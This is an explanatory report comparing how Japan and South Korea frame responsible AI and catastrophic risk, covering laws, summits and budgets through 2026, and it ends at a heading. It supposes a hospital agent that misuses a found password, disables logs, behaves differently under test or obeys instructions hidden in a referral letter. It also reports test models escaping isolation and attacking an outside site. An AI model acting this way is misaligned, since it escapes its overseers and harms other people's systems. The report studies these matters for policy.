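# Responsible AI and catastrophic risk in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

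## What do "responsible AI" and "catastrophic risk" mean?

Responsible AI is the principle that developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) should be fair, transparent, accountable and safe in ordinary use. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes death or disruption on a very large scale, either because people misuse it or because a system acts on its own in ways nobody wanted. Governments in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have written most of their AI policy in terms of responsible AI. Their officials use the phrase almost interchangeably with "trustworthy AI", meaning systems that people can rely on. Before 2026 they said much less about loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

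Both terms are framings, meaning that whoever uses one has chosen which problems, causes and remedies to present as the important ones. Choosing a framing is different from predicting what will happen. A minister may think AI could cause human extinction and still spend the year on a deepfake law because voters complain about deepfakes.

People who work on responsible AI focus on present harms, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes, lost privacy and lost jobs. They trace these to skewed data, careless deployment and unaccountable institutions, and they favour impact assessments, disclosure, audits and a way for people who are harmed to complain. People who worry about catastrophic risk focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They fear that such a model could help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon, or that it could pursue an objective its developers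 did not intend. The most extreme danger is extinction risk, the possibility that humanity does not survive. They favour measures earlier in a model's life, including tests for dangerous capabilities before release and special duties above a certain amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Some also favour halting development.

### One hospital, two sets of tests

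Suppose a hospital connects its patient records to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The agent writes discharge letters and books follow-up visits. A responsible-AI tester would compare its mistakes across age groups and languages, check whether one patient's details appear in another's letter, and ask whether patients know that a machine wrote to them. She would want a doctor to approve each letter, and would ask who is liable if a letter gives the wrong dose. Lay people raise similar concerns. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), the control group mostly named worse health (32.3%), loss of a service or benefit (24.2%) and privacy violations (22.6%). Only participants who had first discussed a story named political and civic harms.

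A tester who worries about loss of control would put the same agent into a simulated copy of the hospital's network and give it a job it could finish only by exceeding its permissions. The tester would then check whether the agent uses a password it finds in a file, switches off the activity log, or behaves differently when the setting looks like a test. The tester would also check for misuse, for instance whether an outsider could turn the agent against the hospital by hiding instructions in a referral letter. A failure at one hospital would not endanger humanity, but it matters to the tester because the same model runs in thousands of other places and a more capable successor may behave the same way.

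She examines one use of AI in one building, while he examines the underlying model. An agent that makes equally few mistakes in every language could still use the stolen password. Much of the practical work overlaps, though, because both testers want access limits, logs and a human who can intervene. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has moved towards the measures both testers want. In 2024 it revised its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to state that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or shows undesired behaviour.

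### Whether to build, and who must prove what

The two concepts differ on whether a model should exist. The OECD text presents trustworthiness as a way to spread adoption and as "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Governments that follow it assume that firms will build and sell AI, and ask how they should do it. For someone who fears loss of control, training a model may be dangerous even before anyone uses it.

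Both camps, however, include people who argue against building some AI systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless states can halt it; one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms. Both institutes defend the choice not to build, but the Distributed AI Research Institute objects to particular systems because of the communities they would hurt, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop a whole class of models because of what they could do. Responsible AI as governments practise it is less radical than either position. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that committee reports in American state legislatures treated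 AI as unavoidable and reduced the problem of algorithmic bias to a requirement for risk assessments.

The burden of proof also shifts. In ordinary product regulation, rules follow once someone points to a harm or to a use with a bad record. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, argues instead that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. If a precaution costs *c* and would fully prevent a loss *L*, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above *c*/*L*, and this threshold falls towards zero as *L* grows. On that reasoning, a developer has to show that disaster is very unlikely, even if no critic has shown that it is coming.

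The same arithmetic is a weakness, because a large enough *L* justifies almost any precaution, including one that deprives a poorer country of years of growth. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) raise a related objection after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They argue that nobody can verify or falsify these scenarios, so numerical probabilities make them seem more precise than they are, and that hardly any of the papers discuss the chips, the owners or the politics on which such a future would depend. This is a reason to doubt confident percentages, but it applies less to testing, since an experimenter can observe whether a model evades a restriction. Their literature search also dates from September 2024, well before the incidents of 2026.

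### From AI ethics to Bletchley

The vocabulary of responsible AI took shape during a surge in published guidelines. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 such documents, dates 64.5% of them to 2017–2019, when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian and the Cambridge Analytica affair exposed the use of personal data for political targeting. About 98% of the guidelines created no legal obligation. The review classifies 47% as dealing only with short-term effects, 2% only with long-term effects, and 52% with both, though "long-term" covers far more than catastrophe. Eight of the documents came from Japan and one from India, a count that partly reflects the languages the reviewers could read.

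The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019. They cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. A month later in Osaka, the leaders of the G20, which includes Japan, South Korea and India, welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. By the time the OECD published *Evolving with innovation*, which explains the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the OECD principles. In these principles, "safety" means that a system works properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, so an official who promises safe AI is not necessarily talking about the risk of losing control of it.

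Concern about catastrophe has other origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to engineers who turned their concerns into research problems, such as how people can supervise a system more capable than themselves. Academics call this field AI safety, and they call the study of present harms AI ethics. Safety researchers see a badly specified objective where ethics researchers see social and technical systems that reproduce old inequities.

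In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and company heads signed it, but few were from the four countries. That November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, agreed to its declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) calls for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and also warns of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, so a government could sign it for either reason.

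Researchers have not combined safety and ethics so easily. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 mixed. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% joined people in the same category. The fields are less separate than that figure suggests, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used both vocabularies. Some writers reject the choice between the two. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage AI does now can worsen other threats to humanity. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the apocalyptic framing nor the list of immediate harms captures what AI may do in the global South.

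### How framings shape rules

Critics concerned with AI ethics have long complained that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI hurts today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. In two of the three experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple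 tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

That result concerns readers' worries, however, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the complaint's premise that fear of extinction produced the investment boom, since the success of ChatGPT may have caused both.

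Evidence about lawmakers is thinner. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on American state legislators. Stories about AI raised engagement by 34% over a control message, and expert information raised it by 28%. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one, but the experiment did not compare either with a framing about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested extinction messages on 1,063 members of the public and concluded that people are more concerned about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaign and policy groups that want to mobilise people, so the finding is about what moves an audience and does not show which danger is greater.

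The traces are easier to see in the rules themselves. Oldenburg and Papyshev contrast the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems largely by their use, with the American executive order of 2023, which attached duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sorting by use suits a regulator worried about a hiring tool, while a compute threshold suits one worried about a model's raw capability. Bareis and colleagues trace wording from the extinction statement to a speech by the president of the European Commission, and they find the same outlook in a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and the governor vetoed. Borrowed wording does not show that the law would otherwise have been different, and Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that they cannot say whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

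### The events of 2026

Most of that research concerns systems that did not yet exist, but in 2026 governments had actual incidents to discuss. In April the American company Anthropic drew their attention with a model named Claude Mythos Preview. Japan Today's *Has AI become too powerful to control?* reports that testers initially isolated the model from the internet, but it went online during testing and emailed a safety manager at the company. In July laboratories disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. In the best-known case, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Japan Today's *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*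 reports his warning that a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

Experts have used both framings to explain the July break-in. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which evaluates new models, told Japan Today that nobody knows how to control such systems reliably. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, answered there that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. They can both be right, since people can lose control of a system through poor engineering. A government that accepts Misra's diagnosis still has to decide who inspects the laboratory. All four governments reacted to these events, in quite different terms.

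### Five kinds of evidence

Official statements, binding rules, spending, signed declarations and opinion polls are all evidence of how a country weighs these concerns. Speeches and strategies have dates, so they are the best guide to when a government's vocabulary changed, but a government can issue them without committing to act. All four governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm but did not commit them to pass a law or spend money.

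A statute shows what a state is prepared to compel, but only if the duty applies to someone. A rule for models above a very high level of training compute, for example, may apply to no domestic firm. The lack of a statute doesn't show that a state leaves companies alone, because ministries can also press them through guidance and procurement.

Budgets show what officials chose to fund over other things. But a small safety budget beside a large subsidy is weak evidence of indifference to safety, because a data centre costs far more than a team of testers. Budget lines also seldom separate work on bias from work on loss of control.

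A scientist who signs a statement on extinction publicly endorses a belief. When companies sign a pledge, as several Asian firms did in Seoul in 2024, outsiders can check their conduct against it. A missing signature is hard to interpret because the person may not have been asked, the text may have circulated only in English, or an employer might have objected.

Polls reach people who don't write strategies or sign letters, but their results depend heavily on the question. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's survey rated existential risks as much less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. A pollster can therefore find the public alarmed by asking how bad a catastrophe would be, or calm by asking how likely it is. Neither question measures salience, which is how prominent a concern is in someone's mind before the interviewer mentions it.

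## Where does catastrophic risk stand in Japan's AI policy?

Japanese governments have treated AI mainly as a way to revive growth and to make up for a shortage of workers. Catastrophic risk entered their policy documents in 2023, through a voluntary code that Japan negotiated with the other G7 countries. It returned in 2026 as a cybersecurity concern, after an American model proved very good at finding flaws in software. In November 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also named loss of control of AI as a security problem. Japan's AI law still does not require companies to guard against it.

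### Human-centred AI and the Hiroshima code

The oldest idea in Japan's AI policy is Society 5.0, which the cabinet adopted in January 2016 as part of a five-year science plan. It is meant to follow the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. Sensors, data and AI would raise output and ease social problems such as ageing. Society 5.0 was meant to correct the problem that organisations shared too little of what they knew.

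In March 2019 a government council added the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. Its seven principles cover human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. The council's concern about human control was that people might rely too heavily on AI or that someone might use it to manipulate them, not that a system might resist correction.

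The Hiroshima AI Process came closer to addressing catastrophic risk. Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in 2023, and the leaders launched the process after their summit in Hiroshima that May. On 30 October they published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code recommends that developers test their models before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, and protect them from theft. It also lists dangers that developers should look for, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same list includes bias, disinformation and threats to democratic values.

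So Japan had presided over a code that named a form of loss of control three years before Takaichi used the phrase. This is weaker evidence about Japanese thinking than it looks, because seven governments and the European Union agreed the code, and its item on self-copying closely follows promises American companies made to the White House in July 2023.

Japanese officials have since quoted the code's general aim, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", far more readily than its list of dangers. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) quoted the aim in its summary of a statement on AI that Takaichi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed on 1 April 2026. The ministry's points on safety cover the Hiroshima process, the safety and security risks of AI models, military uses of AI, and French support for a summit in Japan, but not loss of control.

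### A law without penalties

Parliament passed Japan's AI law on 28 May 2025. As its title suggests, it mostly promotes the research, development and use of AI-related technologies. The legislators described AI as a foundation of economic development and important for national security. They wrote that improper use could encourage crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, and prescribed transparency as the remedy. The whole law has been in force since September 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

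Japan's AI law puts most of its duties on the state, which must draw up a basic plan for AI and maintain an AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures and should try to use AI actively to make their business more efficient and create new industries. If improper use has violated people's rights, officials can study the case and offer guidance or advice. They cannot fine anyone, license a model or take one off the market.

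The South Korean newspaper Asia Today calls this approach "soft law" because the government relied on guidelines and self-regulation to avoid holding back innovation. The government planned to respond to malicious operators by investigating, giving guidance and publishing information. A careless developer therefore faces nothing worse than bad publicity under the AI law itself. Developers also do not have to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it.

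Ministries meanwhile gave "AI safety" a narrow technical meaning. In December 2025 an expert panel at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications finished a draft safety guideline, which Mynavi News' *【総務省】AIの安全性確保へ指針案 事業者に情報漏えい対策要請* (2026) describes. All the dangers in the draft come from outsiders who attack the model. The panel concentrated on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with data until it fails, and prompt injection, which feeds a model instructions that make it leak information or malfunction. It wanted developers to train their models to recognise such instructions and to check answers for confidential material, though it conceded that nobody could remove the risk entirely.

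### The Basic Plan before Claude Mythos

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. A few days earlier, Takaichi told the AI Strategic Headquarters that "AI will dictate our national power" and that Japan should "launch a counteroffensive", as Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* reports. The problem she named was that Japan was behind. She promised more than 1 trillion yen for AI measures and said that over 100,000 officials would get access to Gennai, a generative AI tool built by the government's Digital Agency.

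The plan's guiding phrase was "trustworthy AI", which ministers used for several purposes. The government wanted to host an AI summit to lead international talks on trustworthy AI and, according to The Japan News' *Japan Aims to Host AI Summit in 2028 to Ensure Safety* (2025), to attract AI companies, talent and investment. Mynavi News quotes Yoshimasa Hayashi, the internal affairs minister, as saying that Japan needs to develop trustworthy AI that correctly understands Japanese culture and history, so that the country does not depend too heavily on foreign models. This is an argument for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a country owns or controls. That winter's supplementary budget set aside 189.5 billion yen for AI research and use.

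### What the cabinet changed in July 2026

Takaichi's government began rewriting the plan within six months because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group on 7 April 2026. The model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attack code on its own. On 14 May Takaichi told Masaaki Taira, who heads the ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters, that the search for vulnerabilities was a "race against time", according to Jiji Press' *Risque de cyberattaques avec Claude Mythos*. Taira had brought her a proposal to protect every operator of critical infrastructure. Japan's three largest banks were trying to get access to the model.

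Officials published a draft revision on 19 June and asked the public for comments. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) lists the main additions:

- stronger defences against cyberattacks that use high-performance AI
- a larger role for the Japan AI Safety Institute, a state-backed testing body, in evaluating advanced models
- continued alerts to operators of critical infrastructure, and inspections of important government systems for vulnerabilities
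- support for technology that detects AI-generated disinformation
- closer cooperation with South-East Asia and the rest of the global South.

Asia Today reported in June that the government also planned to use the results of model evaluations to press makers of IT products to fix their software faster. Another new passage called for education that prevents dependence on AI from weakening people's ability to think and judge. The 2019 council had expressed much the same concern.

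The cabinet adopted the revision on 14 July. Citing the Mainichi newspaper, Asia Today reports that ministers described high-performance AI as a core technology for national power and industrial competitiveness, and named its misuse in cyberattacks as a main risk. They wanted software suppliers to find and repair flaws earlier, and defenders in finance, electricity and telecommunications to use powerful AI before attackers did. The newspaper interprets this as a move from self-regulation towards a state-led response. That is true of infrastructure and government systems, but a plan cannot create penalties, and the AI law did not change.

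The additions in the revision that the press reported are about what attackers could do with a model like Mythos. The government could also have drawn a lesson from the model's own behaviour, since Mythos had got online from an isolated test. The cabinet acted just before the laboratories disclosed break-ins later that month.

Asia Today reports that the drafters were enthusiastic about agentic AI, which sets goals and carries out work without detailed human instructions. They wrote that other countries were adopting it quickly and that putting it to practical use early was "directly linked to national power". Someone who fears loss of control would take almost the opposite view, because the independence that makes an agent commercially useful also makes it harder to supervise.

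### Takaichi's statement of 9 November 2026

Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026. Takaichi joined online. In a post on X, which ASCII (2026) reproduces in full, she said she had told the meeting that frontier AI was creating unprecedented opportunities but also "new challenges" for national security, namely misuse, such as in cyberattacks, and "loss of control". She said countries had to work together because the effects cross borders.

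Takaichi did not say what she meant by loss of control. ASCII, a Japanese technology site, takes it in the usual sense of an AI evading human monitoring and shutdown. If that is what she had in mind, she was talking about the same danger as the scientists who warn of catastrophe. But she used the phrase only once, right after mentioning cyberattacks, and when she described an urgent problem at home, the Japanese sentence most naturally refers to the attacks. She did not mention extinction or suggest slowing AI development. She asked for more international discussion of how to promote innovation and deal with risk at the same time.

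Her practical offers were familiar ones. Japan would urge other countries to make real use of the Hiroshima process, would share risk assessments and information with the help of its AI Safety Institute, and would hold its AI summit soon. She also said the government was reviewing the AI law and related rules to deal with new problems.

Takaichi may have had a domestic reason to attend the November meeting. Jiji Press' *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* reports that critics had attacked her for missing a late-evening video call of G7 leaders on 2 October. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary and the government's main spokesman, said that France had sent notice of the November meeting late in the previous week and that she joined because it was important to present Japan's views. Her attendance therefore proves little. Her wording is better evidence because she could have spoken only about cyberattacks,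 as she had in May and July.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety

The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color describes its terms, based on a communiqué from the French president's office. Governments, developers and researchers who sign agree to build a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models. Evaluators are to pay particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and to scenarios in which people lose control of a system. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. They will also strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, including possible losses of control.

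Developers of advanced models also promise to disclose known risks, give qualified independent experts the means to evaluate their systems, set up shutdown mechanisms and strengthen internal oversight. Governments intend to open secure channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The communiqué sets out no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

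Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", in a post printed in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but far fewer governments signed than attended. Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) and Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* both list six governments that signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and civil-society organisations also signed.

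Japan took part but did not sign the Call. Britain and Sierra Leone, whose leaders also attended, did not sign either, and neither did the United States, which sent its treasury secretary. South Korea, Singapore and India are not listed among the signatories or the countries whose leaders took part. This was the position on 10 November 2026, and the Call remains open to new members.

At a press conference that day, Kihara explained Japan's absence. According to ASCII, he said that the government was considering its response in light of international discussion and should not prejudge any approach at this stage. Takaichi had said the night before that countries could reach the shared goal of safe frontier AI in various ways, including through different forms of oversight. Both had reservations about committing Japan to a single form of oversight, though neither disputed that loss of control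 is a danger.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A government that is reviewing its own law has reason to avoid commitments on liability and independent evaluation, and Japan already had its own framework to promote in the Hiroshima process. It also had only a few days' notice of the meeting. Yet signing would have carried little risk, since the communiqué mentions no sanctions, and Japan has signed broader texts at French meetings before. In February 2025 it endorsed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, as did India; CNW's *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* lists both as signatories. The Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* lists Singapore and South Korea. Japan's absence from the Paris Call is weak evidence of indifference to the subject, because Britain, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit, is absent too.

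### The review of the AI law

On 22 October 2026, Kihara chaired the first meeting of a new council on AI and digital reform. In his closing remarks (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議*, 2026), he asked the responsible minister, Furukawa, to advance the review of the AI law and related legislation in order to establish "trustworthy AI", and to further strengthen the AI Safety Institute. He gave no date for a bill.

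Kihara scheduled work on AI adoption before work on governance. By the end of the year, he wanted a picture of Japan in 2030 after its "AI transformation", principles for structural reform, and a plan to speed up adoption, which he hoped would relieve labour shortages and serve the growth strategy. Ministers would settle the remaining points, including "strengthening AI governance", quickly after the New Year. In remarks lasting a few minutes, he used the abbreviation for AI transformation ten times but did not mention cyberattacks, misuse or loss of control.

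*AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises the council's draft agenda, which has five points. They include the law, the legal status of contracts that AI agents conclude, and how AI fits with work legally reserved for licensed professions. Companies had until 30 October to tell the government which rules hindered them.

Four days after the council met, the government's expert panel on AI strategy took up plans for a working group to discuss amendments to the AI law. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) reports that at the same meeting officials presented examples of life in 2030, such as public support that reaches people before they apply for it. They were also concerned about slow adoption, since only 8.9% in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport had introduced or used generative AI. When Takaichi told the Paris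 meeting that Japan was reviewing its law, the review had a minister in charge and a working group planned, but the government had not said which new duties it might impose.

### A new framing or a security addition?

Japan arguably adopted the catastrophic-risk framing during 2026. Its prime minister has used the framing's central term in front of other heads of government. Ministers no longer think self-regulation is enough, they want a state-backed institute to evaluate the most capable models, and they have reopened a law that was barely a year old. The revised plan and the review of that law are domestic decisions, so diplomatic courtesy cannot explain all of this.

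The other reading, that the government has added a security concern to a growth policy, explains more of the record. Most of the measures in the July revision, such as watching for attacks, repairing software and protecting power companies, apply only after someone else has built the model. The catastrophic-risk framing would suggest acting earlier. The evaluations are an exception, but their stated focus is cybersecurity. Asia Today reports that the AI Safety Institute has to seek access to the newest models through closer ties with developers and foreign agencies. The AI law gives it no power to require that access.

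Geography and industry explain part of this. The models that alarmed the Japanese government were American, and no Japanese rule could have stopped Anthropic from training Mythos. A government in that position might greatly fear loss of control and still spend its effort on defence, so its choice of remedies is imperfect evidence of what ministers believe. But Japan's position does not explain why ministers want autonomous agents in use as early as possible, or why governance has to wait until after the New Year when plans for adoption do not.

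Before 2026 the government could treat AI safety as a matter of leaks, bias and unreliable products, and leave most of it to companies. Now that a prime minister has called loss of control a security challenge, officials drafting the amended law will have to say what Japan would do about it. They could give the institute the right to test models before companies sell them in Japan, or require developers to show they can shut a system down. Either step would impose a duty on developers that the 2025 law deliberately avoided.

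## Why does South Korea reject a slowdown while regulating frontier models?

South Korea has a tougher AI law than Japan and a more ambitious plan to build its own frontier AI. Since 22 January 2026, its AI Basic Act has required developers of the largest models to assess their risks, reduce them and report the results to the government. When the heads of American laboratories called for slower development in September 2026, the science minister replied that Korea was not in a position to slow down. The government sees no contradiction between these positions, and holding both has been easy so far because the safety duty starts at an amount of training compute that Korean developers have probably not come near.

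### The Seoul Declaration

The South Korean government had already paired safety with growth in May 2024, when it hosted the second global AI summit with Britain. The leaders of ten countries, including Japan and Singapore, and of the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals. A day later, ministers from a larger group, which also included India, agreed on a statement about severe risks. These risks included a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

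South Korea had therefore endorsed a description of loss of control two years before the incidents of 2026. Neither text was binding, and the safety promises that companies made at the summit were also voluntary. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months after the summit.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), an article-by-article guide from a Seoul law firm, the Act covers companies that develop AI and companies that build services on it. People who only use those services have no duties under the Act.

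Most of the rules concern ordinary products. A company must tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI, and must label what the AI produces. A machine-readable watermark is enough for most output, but people must be able to recognise a deepfake as one. According to the American law firm ZwillGen, official guidelines require AI-generated videos to display a logo throughout.

The law sets stricter responsible AI requirements for high-impact AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in fields such as recruitment and loan screening. Providers decide whether their system qualifies, though they can ask the science minister to confirm it. If it does, they need a plan for managing risks, a way of explaining results, protection for users and a person who supervises the system, and they must keep the records for five years. They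 must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they put the AI into a product, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains.

The duty for frontier models is separate. It applies only when a system meets three conditions at once:

- its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total
- it uses state-of-the-art technology
- it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

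The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its life, set up an organisation to manage them, and send the results to the science minister.

The third condition is odd in a rule about frontier risk because the Korean drafters described the danger in terms of people's rights, as they had for hiring tools. Someone worried about loss of control would ask whether a model can escape supervision, regardless of which rights it might then affect. The wording may exclude little in practice, since a model that could switch off a hospital threatens people's rights. But it gives a developer grounds to argue that the rule doesn't cover its model, which a compute threshold alone would not.

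*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described the frontier duty as a world first. This overstates its novelty, because the European Union's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those at or above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, had applied since August 2025.

The Act also applies to foreign companies. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the American government's guide for its exporters, a company without a Korean office may have to appoint a representative there if it exceeds 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue, or a million daily users in Korea. The representative also handles the safety results for large-scale models, so the Act's frontier duty can apply to American models offered in Korea. Japan's AI law gives officials no comparable power over foreign developers.

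Enforcement is light for now. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the science ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year in which it will generally neither investigate nor fine anyone. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. Companies therefore have legal duties that the ministry will not normally enforce before January 2027. It makes exceptions for serious cases, such as loss of life or human-rights violations, but a frontier model that evaded its safeguards during a test and hurt nobody would not clearly qualify.

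### Does the frontier duty reach any Korean model?

Engineers estimate the compute behind a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. During training, each parameter is used in about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the correction. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count.

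Upstage, a Korean start-up in the state's sovereign model programme, released a model called Solar Open around the start of 2026. By its published figures the model has about 12 billion active parameters, out of 102 billion in all, and learned from about 20 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (12 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (20 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

or 1.4% of the threshold. A successor with ten times as many active parameters and twice the data would still use less than a third of 10<sup>26</sup>. With 20 trillion tokens, a model would need more than 830 billion active parameters to qualify. The rule is rough, and it leaves out later stages of training that the Act's cumulative count presumably includes, but such corrections are unlikely to close a seventyfold gap. The duty does not touch Solar Open, and it probably touches no other Korean model yet.

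The government's budget proposal for 2027 could change this. It set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. If each chip sustains 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a cautious assumption for that generation, together they would do 10<sup>19</sup> a second and pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 116 days. If the government gave all of them to one developer for four months, that developer would probably produce the first Korean model covered by the country's own safety rule.

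### The top-three goal and the sovereign model

President Lee Jae Myung wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. It already ranks in the top three by number of models on Stanford University's list of notable AI models. Money Today reports that the list included eight from Korea in 2025, up from one the year before, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China. But the number of models is a poor measure of how capable they are. At an event in May 2026, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that the state's AI budget was about as much as a single American technology company invests. He said Korea lacked the chips to compete with models such as Claude Mythos, but he wanted it to try anyway.

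The government's main instrument is a contest between domestic companies, the sovereign model programme (*Dokpamo* for short in Korean). The state gives the companies it picks chips, data and help with recruiting, then drops some after each evaluation and concentrates the resources on the rest. Critics complain that this takes too long and spreads the chips too thinly at the start. The National Assembly's budget office has pointed to disputes about participants' use of foreign components and the fairness of the criteria, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 나랏돈 10조…‘집행 성적표’가 관건*. Ha Jung-woo, who runs the presidential National AI Strategy Committee day to day, conceded in September that the first two evaluations both had shortcomings (안 (2026), in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*). The government plans to link the programme to a new, larger frontier project after a third evaluation in early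 2027.

Ha's argument for a Korean model is about access. In June 2026 the American government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The following month Ha told business leaders that countries were beginning to manage such models as they manage nuclear weapons, and that a country with at least one of its own could respond to such controls (헤럴드경제's *AI models now strategic assets like nuclear weapons* (2026)). Ha used the comparison to argue that South Korea should have its own model, though people who fear catastrophe often use it to argue for joint control of the technology.

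### "Safe acceleration"

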